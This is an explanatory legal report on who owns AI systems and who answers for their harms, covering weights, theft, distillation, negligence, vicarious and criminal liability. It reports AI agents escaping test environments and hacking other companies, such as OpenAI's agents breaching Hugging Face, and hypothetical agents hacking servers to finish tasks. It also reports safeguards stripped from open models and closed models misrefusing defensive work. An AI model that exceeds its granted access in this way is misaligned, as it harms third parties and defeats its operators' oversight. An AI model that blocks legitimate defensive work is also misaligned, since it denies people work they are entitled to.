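# Ownership, liability and duties to report for organisations that control capable AI systems

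## What an organisation owns and controls when it has an AI system

An AI system consists of files, machines and permissions. An organisation that "has" one usually owns some of these, rents others and keeps the rest secret. The law deals with two kinds of organisation. A developer trains a model, which is the program at the core of the system. A deployer uses a model or an AI agent built on one. An agent is a system that takes actions, such as running code or using websites, with little or no human approval of each step. OpenAI is both a developer and a deployer when it offers its own models to customers, while a bank that runs a support agent on a rented model is only a deployer.

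Legislatures, regulators and courts can require an organisation that has an AI system to pay for harm, tell the authorities about risks and accidents, hand the system over or open it to inspection, and stop running it. Constitutional protection of property against seizure can limit their power to make the organisation hand the system over, so it matters whether the system is property. An order to stop running the system achieves little if the organisation can no longer shut it down.

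### The parts and the rights in them

No single legal right covers a whole AI system. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide to US law by the firm Sidley Austin, discusses each part separately. The table is based on that guide for weights, code, data and agents, and on ordinary property and contract law for the rest.

| Part | What it is | Main protection in US law | Weak point |
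|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers a model learns in training | Trade secret and contract | Copyright is unlikely |
| Code | Human-written programs that train and run the model | Copyright | The algorithm and the overall design stay free to copy |
| Training data | Text, images and other material | Trade secret and contract; thin copyright in an original selection | Much of the material belongs to other people |
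| Hardware | Chips and servers | Title, or a lease | The owner is often another company |
| User accounts | Permission to use the model over the internet | Contract | Terms bind only those who agreed to them |
| Running agents | A model at work with tools and passwords | No separate right; the operator sets the permissions | The operator answers for what the agent does |

Weights matter most because these numbers carry the system's abilities. Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that a model consists of billions of them, and that anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. Developers also tend to hold weights for models the public doesn't know about. Anthropic, for example, told reporters in August 2026 that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to release (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger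 "Model 2"*, 2026).

Trade secret law is the main protection for weights. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 and the similar laws of most states protect information if it has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means, and if its holder makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret (National Law Review, *AI May Be the Missing Link to Your Company's Trade Secret Theft*). Weights on a well-guarded server easily meet both conditions. Trade secret protection does not require a human author (Law360, *Trade Secrets Emerge As Path For Cos. To Protect AI Works*, 2025). A holder who proves misappropriation can get an injunction and damages.

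Theft of an AI trade secret is hard to prove. In early 2026 a federal judge dismissed xAI's trade secret claims against OpenAI because xAI had not pleaded facts that tied OpenAI's own conduct to what former xAI employees had allegedly taken. Mondaq's *The Black Box Problem In AI Trade Secret Litigation* argues that it would be harder still to show that a particular stolen file shaped a finished model, since even the people who build models cannot trace their workings. Trade secret law also gives no protection against a rival who develops the same thing independently or reverse engineers it. Companies still sue, and *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* (Schliep, 2026) attributes this partly to how little other intellectual property law offers them.

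Copyright would be a stronger right in one respect, because it does not depend on secrecy and would still apply if the weights became public. As of mid-2026, though, Chambers knew of no US decision that squarely established copyright in weights. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that it probably does not exist. US copyright requires a human author, and the Copyright Office asks whether a person exercised "creative control" over the work. A developer chooses the data and the training method, but a largely automated, partly random process sets the values of the weights. The Office likens someone who prompts an image generator to a client who instructs a commissioned artist, and Henderson and Lemley see the developer's role in producing weights in much the same way. They add that the Copyright Act excludes procedures, systems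 and methods of operation, and that weights are in effect the procedure by which a model turns inputs into outputs.

A reasonable argument for copyright in model weights is that object code, the binary code a computer executes, is also unreadable and functional, yet copying it verbatim infringes copyright, and anyone who downloads weights copies them verbatim. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights. That seems right, but it extends guidance about AI-generated pictures and text to a different kind of object, and the courts have not settled the matter. A fallback claim, that weights are a protected compilation of the training data, looks weak while developers do not own most of that data. European law, unlike US law, has a separate database right that rewards investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting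 contents, and Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* considers it as a way to protect weights.

Other people may also have rights in the same file. Some models can reproduce long passages of books word for word. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) argues that if such a model therefore contains a "copy" of a book in the legal sense, making the model was direct infringement, and so is downloading its weights to a company's server. A defence such as fair use might still excuse either act. The Copyright Office considers whatever the weights contain to be a fixed copy, though no case law supports this view, and Chambers treats the question as open. Two California district court decisions of June 2025 found that training on copyrighted books was fair use on the facts before them. One of them, against Anthropic, held that keeping a library of pirated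 books was not fair use, and Anthropic settled for about $1.5 billion. A developer could therefore have no copyright in its weights while many authors have claims over them.

Hardware raises fewer questions of ownership, but it often belongs to another organisation. Amazon, for example, is both a major investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power. Relying on another organisation's machines can create security risks. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that attackers broke into a cloud provider that hosted research machines for Fireworks, an AI infrastructure company, and then reached Fireworks' own development machines and data.

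### Where title and control come apart

Copying a weights file leaves the original in place and produces a copy that works just as well. If someone else obtains a copy, the organisation can therefore keep all its rights in the model but have no control over what that copy does.

A developer has the most control when it keeps the model's weights on servers it controls and sells access over the internet. It can then filter requests, ban accounts or withdraw the model from everyone. In June 2026, after a letter from the US Commerce Department, Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide within hours. A model's abilities are harder to protect than its weights, because someone without access to the weights can train a new model on the stronger model's outputs and so acquire some of its abilities. This is called distillation. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of opening more than 24,000 fraudulent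 accounts and generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models for distillation, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA were warning of industrial-scale campaigns by six China-based firms.

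Anthropic's terms of service forbade what it described, but terms of service are a contract, so they do not bind a stranger who finds a model's outputs posted online and never agreed to them. Henderson and Lemley note that some US courts will also not enforce a contract term that forbids copying that copyright law allows. In late 2024, they knew of no developer that had gone beyond suspending accounts to seek damages or an injunction for breach of its usage terms.

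In an open-weight release, by contrast, the developer lets anyone download the weights. Most such releases are not fully open source, because the developer withholds the training code and data, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains. Publishing the weights ends any trade secret in them, which leaves the developer to rely on its licence. Standard open-source licences are essentially copyright licences, as *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) observes. If there is no copyright in weights, such a licence can work only as a contract, with a contract's limits. Many developers write their own licences instead, and *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) finds no consensus on how open-source principles apply to weights.

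A developer loses practical control of a model when it releases the weights. Users run the model on their own hardware, where the developer has no accounts to ban, and they can remove its safeguards, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. No one has a full list of who is running which models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. A shutdown order to the developer would affect only the copies on the developer's own machines.

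Whether that is a defect depends on who needs the control. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, partly because defenders need capable models that they can run themselves. Shortly before, OpenAI's agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face turned to open-weight models for part of its investigation because the safeguards on closed models misclassified the work as an attack.

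Theft produces the same loss of control without the developer's consent. The developer keeps its own copy and whatever rights it had, and it can sue for misappropriation, but a judgment against an unidentified intruder or a foreign intelligence service recovers nothing. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3 on a five-level security scale from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that Reuters could not verify this. According to Gupta's account of the same report, *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, level 3 should deter ordinary criminals but may not stop a state. Better protection would mean cutting systems off from outside networks and limiting employees' access, which could slow the companies'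 own research.

### A thing whose behaviour nobody wrote

Current law treats an AI system as a thing. It cannot own property, owe money or be sued, and schemes to give it legal personality remain proposals. According to Chambers, US law does not recognise an AI system as a legal actor and attributes an agent's acts to those who deploy and operate it and set its objectives, tools and permissions. Chambers is writing about intellectual property, where US courts have held that an AI system can be neither an author nor an inventor.

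An AI model is unusual because its developer did not decide in detail what it would do. Programmers spell out the steps that ordinary software follows, but a developer who trains a model chooses the data and a way of scoring outputs, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to improve the scores. The developer can encourage a kind of behaviour, for example by training the model on examples of it, but does not set the individual weights. That makes copyright in the weights doubtful. It also makes the model hard to predict, because the developer cannot tell from the weights what it will do in a new situation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded in an April 2025 essay quoted by Mondaq that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work".

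Testing helps only up to a point, because an evaluation covers some situations, and users, attackers and other software create many more. The test itself can also go wrong. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which the company's models, running without their cyber safeguards for an evaluation, reached the internet through a misconfiguration and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026) describes how OpenAI's systems got out of a testing environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Axios reports that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of misaligned behaviour in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

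Much of the law on paying for harm depends on what the defendant could have foreseen. The main route to compensation is tort law, which lets an injured person sue whoever wrongfully caused the injury. The usual standard is negligence, under which the defendant pays if it failed to take reasonable care. If a court considers the injury unforeseeable, the victim typically gets nothing in negligence (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*). For a few activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, courts instead apply strict liability, and the defendant pays whether or not it took care.

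Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a model to make money, and the model hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended or predicted. Whether this was foreseeable depends on how broadly the court frames the question. If the court asks about this model, these accounts and this method, the answer is probably no. If it asks whether an AI system might pursue a harmless goal by harmful means, the answer is much closer to yes, and van der Merwe and colleagues, writing in May 2024, think the developer in their example arguably could have foreseen it. Since the incidents of 2026, a developer will find it harder to claim surprise at the general kind of harm, though it may still be unable to predict which of its models will do what, or when. The choice between the broad question and the narrow one is largely the court's, and foreseeability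 is a flexible enough concept that courts in different states may choose differently.

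## Who answers for what an autonomous system does

Foreseeability matters only once the victim has someone to sue. The victim cannot sue the AI system itself, so a court has to connect what the system did to a person or an organisation. Courts already have rules that make people and companies answer for their tools, employees and animals. Lawyers are now trying these rules on AI agents, but each rule is hard to apply when an agent does something that nobody intended or foresaw.

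### A tool in someone's hands

The simplest approach treats an AI system as a tool, so whoever uses it answers for the result. The best-known decision of this kind is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him that a traveller could apply for the reduced fare up to 90 days after the ticket was issued. Air Canada's policy excluded claims made after travel, and the airline refused the refund. The Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered it to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages.

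In *Moffatt*, Air Canada denied liability for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, and gave no reason. The tribunal member took this to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", called that "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the website. Press accounts, such as The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, present the separate-entity argument as the airline's own. Because the claim was for negligent misrepresentation, the tribunal member still had to find that Air Canada had been careless, and the airline had filed no evidence about how the chatbot worked. *Moffatt* therefore does not make a company automatically liable for whatever its chatbot tells people. It is also a small-claims ruling from British Columbia that binds no other court. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*,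 calls it an incremental step from older cases about pre-programmed tools.

Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over a browser whose Assistant can enter a user's password-protected Amazon account and shop there. It sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal anti-hacking statute. In March 2026 a district judge granted Amazon an injunction, finding that the customer's permission was no substitute for Amazon's, as Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) recounts. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated the injunction. It held that the user, not the AI tool, "accesses" the website, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). The ruling is narrow, and The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* notes that the judges left open whether Perplexity could be liable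 in tort for what the Assistant does.

Treating an agent as its user's tool works well when a shopper asks for a purchase and gets it, but much less well when the agent improvises. In a May 2026 discussion paper described by The Business Times, a Singapore working group imagines a personal assistant agent told to sign its user up for a class at midnight. The server that holds her data is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks it and leaks other people's personal information. Its reasoning log shows that it would normally have checked with her first, but she was asleep and the class might fill up. If the agent is only a tool, the hacking counts as her act, even though she was asleep. A court could more sensibly ask whether she, or the company that supplied the agent, was careless in giving it so much freedom, but it may find that neither was.

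The California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, passed as AB 316 and in force since 1 January 2026, stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm". They can still defend themselves in other ways, including with evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

### Employees, animals and companies

An employer is liable for the wrongs of its employees even if it chose and supervised them with care. Several scholars want to extend this rule, called vicarious liability, to AI agents, because the victim would not have to prove that the company itself did anything wrong. The victim would still have to prove that the agent, within the scope of its work, did something that would be a wrong if a person had done it.

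Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks tort law can deal with an AI system's deliberate wrongs more easily than its carelessness. In his view, an agent that pursues ends in service of its goals can have the intention tort law requires, whether or not it is conscious. Carelessness is harder to judge because a model may produce a medical diagnosis without any deliberation that a court could call unreasonable. One solution is to compare the model's error rate with that of competent doctors, but if most competent doctors come to rely on the same model, it can never fall below their standard.

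It can also be hard to decide whether an agent's act falls within the scope of its work. Ramakrishnan imagines an agent that goes online to buy party supplies and, in an unrelated exchange, defrauds someone. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, an employer does not answer for an independent course of conduct that the employee did not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. An agent's most erratic behaviour is therefore the least likely to fall within the scope of its work. Hacking to finish an assigned task is more likely to, because a court could well treat a bad strategy for the task as part of the job. The Hugging Face breach may be an example, since OpenAI attributed it to "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", in a statement quoted in Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026).

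Vicarious liability has one real advantage over negligence, in that it can cover purely financial loss, meaning loss that does not follow from injury or property damage. In negligence, a defendant generally owes a stranger nothing for such loss. If an agent cheats a stranger out of money while trying to keep its user's business profitable, a careless developer may owe the victim nothing, whereas an employer would have to pay for an employee's fraud. Ramakrishnan concedes this but would rather have courts widen the developer's own duty of care.

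Mondaq's *Agentic AI Part II* suggests that, under existing agency law, a business that uses an agent to deal with customers may be bound by what they reasonably believe the agent has authority to do. It also suggests that a business may adopt an unauthorised act by knowingly keeping the benefit. These rules work for contracts and bookings, but they don't help a stranger whose server the agent has wrecked, because the stranger didn't rely on any appearance of authority and the business gained no benefit from the damage.

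Animals are in some ways a closer comparison, because nobody decides in detail what they do. Someone who keeps a tiger is liable for the harm it does, however strong the cage was. Under the traditional common-law rule, a dog's keeper is strictly liable only if they knew, or had reason to know, that this dog was unusually dangerous, although many US states have stricter statutes on bites. Developers would argue that their models should be treated like dogs. That rule would discourage testing, because a company that found its model tended to break out of test environments would be worse off than one that had not looked. The comparison also fails when the keeper gives the animal away, as a developer does by releasing a model's weights. Courts typically decline to impose strict liability on the maker of a dangerous object once it has left the maker's possession, as van der Merwe and colleagues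 point out.

The remaining route is to hold the company itself responsible. A company answers for what its staff do at work and has duties of its own, such as making sure that its models are tested before release and monitored while they run. Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, told a Washington panel in October 2026, "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company" (Keith, 2026, *AI Rogue Agents Raise Liability Questions for Tech Companies*).

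Ramakrishnan also prefers this route, and illustrates why with a model that tells a user a poisonous mushroom is edible because it looked the answer up in a bad database its developer had attached. The model may have behaved sensibly, while the developer was careless about the database. The weakness is that the victim has to find such a lapse, and bears the loss if the company took reasonable care and the agent still did something terrible.

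### Crimes without a guilty mind

In criminal law the gap is wider, because most serious offences require a guilty mind. A person who knowingly exploits an unknown vulnerability to break into another organisation's systems commits a crime, but Alston & Bird (2026) observe that the question becomes more complex when an autonomous agent does the same thing. The main hacking offences in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act require intent. Some of them require only recklessness about the damage, or no particular state of mind about it, but the unauthorised access must still be intentional. Wire fraud requires an intent to defraud. An engineer who starts a training run and leaves it unattended overnight has neither kind of intent.

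Prosecuting the company does not solve this. American federal courts convict a company by attributing to it the guilty mind of an employee who acted within the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. If no employee meant to hack anyone, there is no guilty mind to attribute. Courts are unlikely to use the AI agent's own aims instead, even if Ramakrishnan is right that an agent can have intentions. In the Perplexity case, the Ninth Circuit reasoned that "the CFAA contemplates access by a person" (quoted in Ballard Spahr, 2026). Wilson Sonsini reports that the court also urged caution about expanding a mainly criminal statute to new technologies.

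The gap affects compensation too, because a victim can sue under the Act only over conduct that violates it. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) asked in *AI Gone Rogue* what OpenAI and Anthropic might face under the Act, one day before the Ninth Circuit ruled. The ruling only partly helps the companies. Perplexity's users had asked for the access, whereas OpenAI was running its own agents, so a court could not attribute the break-in to an outside user. Repetition also weakens the defence, because a company that runs the same agents unchanged after several break-ins, knowing that another is practically certain, comes close to intending it.

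A Senate bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, would attach the mental element of a hacking offence to the decision to run an AI agent rather than to the break-in. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced it on 1 October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it would apply to an operator who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage, and to a developer who fails to implement reasonable safeguards despite knowing, or having reason to know, of the agent's hacking capabilities. The developer rule is close to making negligence a crime, and Murphy spoke of prison for executives. The operator rule, at least in this summary, seems to require that the agent itself be reckless, which would again raise the question of a program's state of mind. Dickinson Wright was still describing the proposal as a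 bill on 9 November.

### Four firms and one damaged server

Responsibility is harder to assign when several firms have helped build or run the system. Suppose a developer publishes an open-weight model trained to refuse hacking requests. A second firm downloads the model, removes the refusals to make it useful for security testing, and republishes it. A third builds it into an agent that chases unpaid invoices, and runs the agent on servers rented from a fourth. While looking for a debtor's address, the agent breaks into the systems of a company that none of the four has ever dealt with and wipes its customer records.

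The third firm is the obvious defendant. It set the task, chose the tools and could have required a person to approve anything unusual. If it took no care over any of these decisions, it probably owes damages for negligence. If a court accepted the comparison between agents and employees, the firm might owe damages even if it had been careful, because the agent broke in to do its job.

The second firm removed the safeguard that might have prevented the attack. It would argue that it made a tool for professionals and that the third firm's use of it broke the chain of causation. According to Van der Merwe and colleagues, the modern trend is to excuse a defendant on this ground only if the later misuse was unforeseeable. Misuse of a freely downloadable model is fairly easy to foresee. A clear warning and some control over who could download the model would help the firm.

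The original developer is the hardest case. Vicarious liability does not apply, because the model no longer acts on the developer's behalf. Ramakrishnan compares the developer to a non-profit that trains a wayward youth, who later commits a wrong while working for someone else. Ramakrishnan thinks a negligence claim is plausible against a developer that released a model with no safeguards, but "much less clear" where someone else removed them, partly because such claims could make open release unaffordable. Yet if developers know that others can remove a model's refusals cheaply, a careful developer would assess the model as it will be without them. On that view, the safeguards do little to excuse the developer, and liability depends on whether releasing those capabilities was reasonable.

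The fourth firm, the host, probably owes nothing if it did not know what its customer was running. Its position changes if the victim sends it evidence of the attack and it leaves the agent running. Ramakrishnan argues that a cloud provider should be liable if it supplies computing power in reckless disregard of strong evidence of harm, and suggests that parties this far from the model should perhaps be liable only for gross negligence or recklessness.

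The kind of loss matters as much as the choice of defendant. If the agent had tricked the stranger into paying a false invoice, the rule on purely financial loss could defeat a negligence claim against all four firms. A claim for wiped records is stronger, although courts disagree on whether data counts as property.

Contracts between the firms behind an AI system do not bind an injured third party, but they can determine which firm ultimately pays. Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider's updated commercial terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. A deployer with such a contract may have to pay the victim without being able to recover any of the money from the provider. The victim also has to work out which firm did what, mostly from logs that the firms hold, while each firm blames the others. Where the law makes each defendant pay only its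 own share, the share of a bankrupt or untraceable firm goes unpaid. Some model statutes would therefore make the firms jointly liable. The AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced in the U.S. Senate in September 2025, instead has separate sections on the liability of developers and of deployers.

### Electronic persons and responsible operators

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, in the long run, giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they cause. The request was part of a resolution on civil law rules for robotics, which was not binding.

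More than 150 experts in robotics, law and other fields opposed the idea of making robots legal persons in a 2018 open letter, arguing that it overestimated what robots could do. Other critics feared that manufacturers would use it to avoid their own responsibility. Another objection is practical: a robot without money can't compensate anyone, so a person or company has to fund or insure it, and the law could just as well make them liable directly. Companies are also legal persons without minds, but people invest in them and run them, and those people lose money if the company has to pay.

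By October 2020 the Parliament had changed course, declaring that AI systems did not need legal personality and proposing a regulation on the liability of operators instead. Under its draft, a "frontend" operator controlled a risk connected with the system's operation and benefited from running it. A "backend" operator continuously defined the technology's features and supplied data and essential support. For high-risk systems, both would have been liable without fault, up to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and certain other losses, and would have had to insure against that liability. Neither could have avoided it by arguing that the system had acted autonomously. For other systems, an operator could have avoided liability by proving that it had taken due care. The draft never became law. The Commission proposed a narrower directive on fault and proof in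 2022 and withdrew it in 2025.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and Winter, 2025) proposes that the law impose duties on AI agents directly, without making them legal persons or giving them rights, and that developers design agents to refuse illegal orders. Courts would then have a standard for an agent's conduct even when no human meant any harm, which would fill part of the gap in criminal law. The victim still could not collect compensation from the agent, because it would own nothing. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein) goes further and proposes letting some AI systems own property, make contracts and bring claims, partly so that they have something to lose. A victim could then, in principle, collect from the system. Both remain academic proposals.

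### Systems that nobody claims

All of these schemes except full personality require a known human or company behind the system, and sometimes none can be found. A criminal may run a stolen or downloaded model from rented machines under a false name, or an agent may keep running after its operator has lost track of it. American courts let a victim sue unnamed defendants and demand records from hosting companies, but those records do not identify a customer who gave false details. The Parliament's 2020 draft would have made the operator compensate the victim if someone who tampered with the system could not be traced or could not pay, but the victim would still have had to find the operator.

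Even agents from a well-known company can be hard to trace. According to Dickinson Wright, independent researchers linked a May 2026 attack on the RubyGems software registry to OpenAI agents partly through packages with "oai" in their names. An agent trying to stay anonymous would not leave such clues.

Two bills in Congress would make agents easier to identify. Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). A June summary of the draft from Warner's office (2026) describes a Federal Trade Commission registry of trusted agents and a requirement that agents make clear to websites that they have valid authorisation. FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents* reports that the draft would also require providers to keep real-time records that the user can review, and bar them from passing an agent's authority to other agents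 without the user's specific consent. In the House, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler want the standards agency NIST to write standards within a year of enactment so that companies can identify the agents on their networks and "know exactly who's behind them". Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the standards would be voluntary for most organisations, although the bill would push federal contractors to meet them.

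A registry would mostly list companies that were easy to find anyway. It could affect the rest indirectly, because Warner's draft would let platforms block unregistered agents, leaving those agents with fewer services to use. That might keep an anonymous shopping agent out of a store, but it would not stop an agent that gets access by breaking into a server.

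## Liability for carelessness and for defective products

A victim who has identified a company behind the system will usually sue it for negligence, which Ramakrishnan calls the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under current American law. The victim must prove that the company owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm. A product defect claim can be easier to prove because it focuses more on the product than on the company's conduct, but American courts have not settled whether AI systems are products.

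### The duty of care

A company owes a duty of care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk of physical injury or property damage, including people it has never dealt with. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that a developer can breach this duty by carelessly developing, storing or releasing a model. A stranger can therefore sue the developer if an agent escapes from an internal test and damages the stranger's computers.

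The duty is less certain when someone uses a model to hurt another person. After a gunman killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025, survivors and victims' families sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged or enabled the attack. OpenAI replied to one of the suits that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him, according to Curley (2026), in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. American law generally does not require anyone to protect strangers from other people's crimes. The best-known exception is *Tarasoff* (1976), in which the California Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist must take reasonable steps to protect someone a patient seriously threatens.

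The families can argue that they don't need an exception, because OpenAI did more than fail to act. One complaint alleges that ChatGPT told the accused man a shooting would gain national attention "if children are involved", according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. If OpenAI's own product added to the danger, the ordinary duty of care fits the case much better, and the dispute is then about what the company could have foreseen. *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the court in late November 2026 to dismiss amended versions of the claims. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

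The duty is also narrow where the only injury is emotional, as it is for purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a careless developer whose model talks to a child in a highly sexualised way and causes severe distress. Under existing negligence doctrine, the developer would not be liable to the child. He proposes that courts recognise a duty to take care not to release an agent that does things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. He also suggests that courts could base a duty on what people can clearly expect of a safe model. Courts have not yet adopted either proposal.

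### Breach and the cost of precautions

The best-known test for breach comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was away. Under this test, a company should take a precaution if the cost of the precaution (B) is less than the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the resulting loss (L).

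Suppose a developer could spend $2 million on isolating its test environment, and an agent that escaped from it would cause $5 billion in damage. If the probability of an escape is one in 1,000, the expected damage is $5 million and the developer should pay for the isolation. If the probability is one in 100,000, the expected damage is $50,000 and the developer need not pay. The break-even probability is one in 2,500.

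Nobody knows which figure is right, because a new model has no accident record comparable to barge owners' long experience of loose barges. A developer would need roughly 7,500 test programmes without an escape to be 95% confident that the probability was below one in 2,500, and it runs each programme once, on a model that it soon replaces. Developers also tend to state their own risk estimates in words. Anthropic raised its estimate from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, but a court cannot multiply either term by $5 billion.

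The example also simplifies the calculation by assuming that isolation would prevent every escape. If it would prevent only half of them, the break-even probability doubles to one in 1,250. The cost of a precaution can also include benefits that other people lose when a developer delays or restricts a useful model. Ramakrishnan considers it an advantage of negligence law that courts can take those benefits into account. Judges usually ask juries what a reasonable company would have done, and rarely ask them to do the calculation. Lawyers argue about likelihood, severity and cost without putting numbers on them.

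A plaintiff's best strategy is therefore to find a cheap precaution the company omitted. With $5 billion at stake, a $20,000 alarm that would prevent the accident is worth buying even if the probability is one in a hundred thousand, so the two sides need not agree on P. Evidence of earlier trouble also helps, because it makes a low estimate of P hard to defend. A public interest law nonprofit sued OpenAI in September 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the company already knew its agents were running amok without proper safeguards (Atkins 2026, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). In May 2024, Van der Merwe and colleagues had considered a comparable hypothetical accident, in which a computer worm escapes a developer's test environment, and thought it plausible that the developer would be liable.

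A plaintiff may know what the model did but not what the company did wrong. In ordinary accident cases, courts can apply *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". If a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by, a jury may infer that someone in the warehouse was careless, because barrels do not usually fall out of windows otherwise. Ramakrishnan wants a similar rule for models that clearly malfunction, for example by encouraging a child's suicide. The jury could then find for the plaintiff without further evidence of carelessness. Under a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had taken care.

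The problem with this proposal is that careful developers' models also misbehave sometimes, and nobody yet knows how often. If even the best available training leaves models giving a terrible answer occasionally, one such answer is weak evidence of carelessness. The stronger version would then come close to strict liability, because a developer would struggle to prove that it had taken adequate care. Ramakrishnan supports the rule partly for practical reasons. He expects that victims of such egregious behaviour could usually find enough evidence of carelessness to reach a jury, but the expense of doing so lowers their settlements and may stop some of them from suing.

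### Industry custom, statutes and published promises

Courts look to an industry's habits when they decide what care was reasonable. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that failure to follow safety standards and best practices is generally strong evidence of negligence. Following them is not a complete defence, because a whole industry can be careless. Judge Learned Hand made that point in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). He found tugboats unfit for their voyage because they lacked working radios, which would have let them receive storm warnings, even though most tugs did not carry radios.

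The main written evidence of custom among frontier developers is their safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities each company tests for and the safeguards it will apply. If most of the leading companies test whether a model can break out of its environment, a company that does not will have trouble explaining why. A company that breaks its own framework will also find it awkward to tell a jury that the precaution it promised was impractical. The promise does not fix the legal standard, however, since the company may have promised more than reasonable care requires.

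Plaintiffs are already using OpenAI's public documents this way. *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* (Field, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, sued OpenAI over a schedule that ChatGPT allegedly designed for tapering off her seizure medication. She died in February. The complaint relies on OpenAI's Model Spec, a public rulebook for its models' behaviour. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* explains that users cannot override the Model Spec's rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but that its guidance against regulated medical advice has less authority.

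That is good evidence that OpenAI knew how to build a firm refusal, but weaker evidence that a reasonable company would have refused all advice about prescriptions, because OpenAI reports that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week. A complete refusal would deprive many of them of useful help. A narrower refusal, covering plans to stop an essential drug without consulting a doctor, would be easier to defend.

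Breaking a statute can be stronger evidence of negligence than departing from custom. If the legislature passed the statute to protect people like the victim from this kind of harm, many courts treat the violation as conclusive or nearly conclusive proof of negligence, a doctrine called negligence per se. Four suits against OpenAI in California invoke the state's criminal ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). The word "deliberately" is an obstacle because the plaintiffs have to prove that the company had criminal intent, even though its employees may not have known about the conversations. The new state laws on AI disclosure could also become evidence of what reasonable care requires. Ramakrishnan notes that the findings in California's law call for developers to take "due care" in proportion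 to foreseeable risks.

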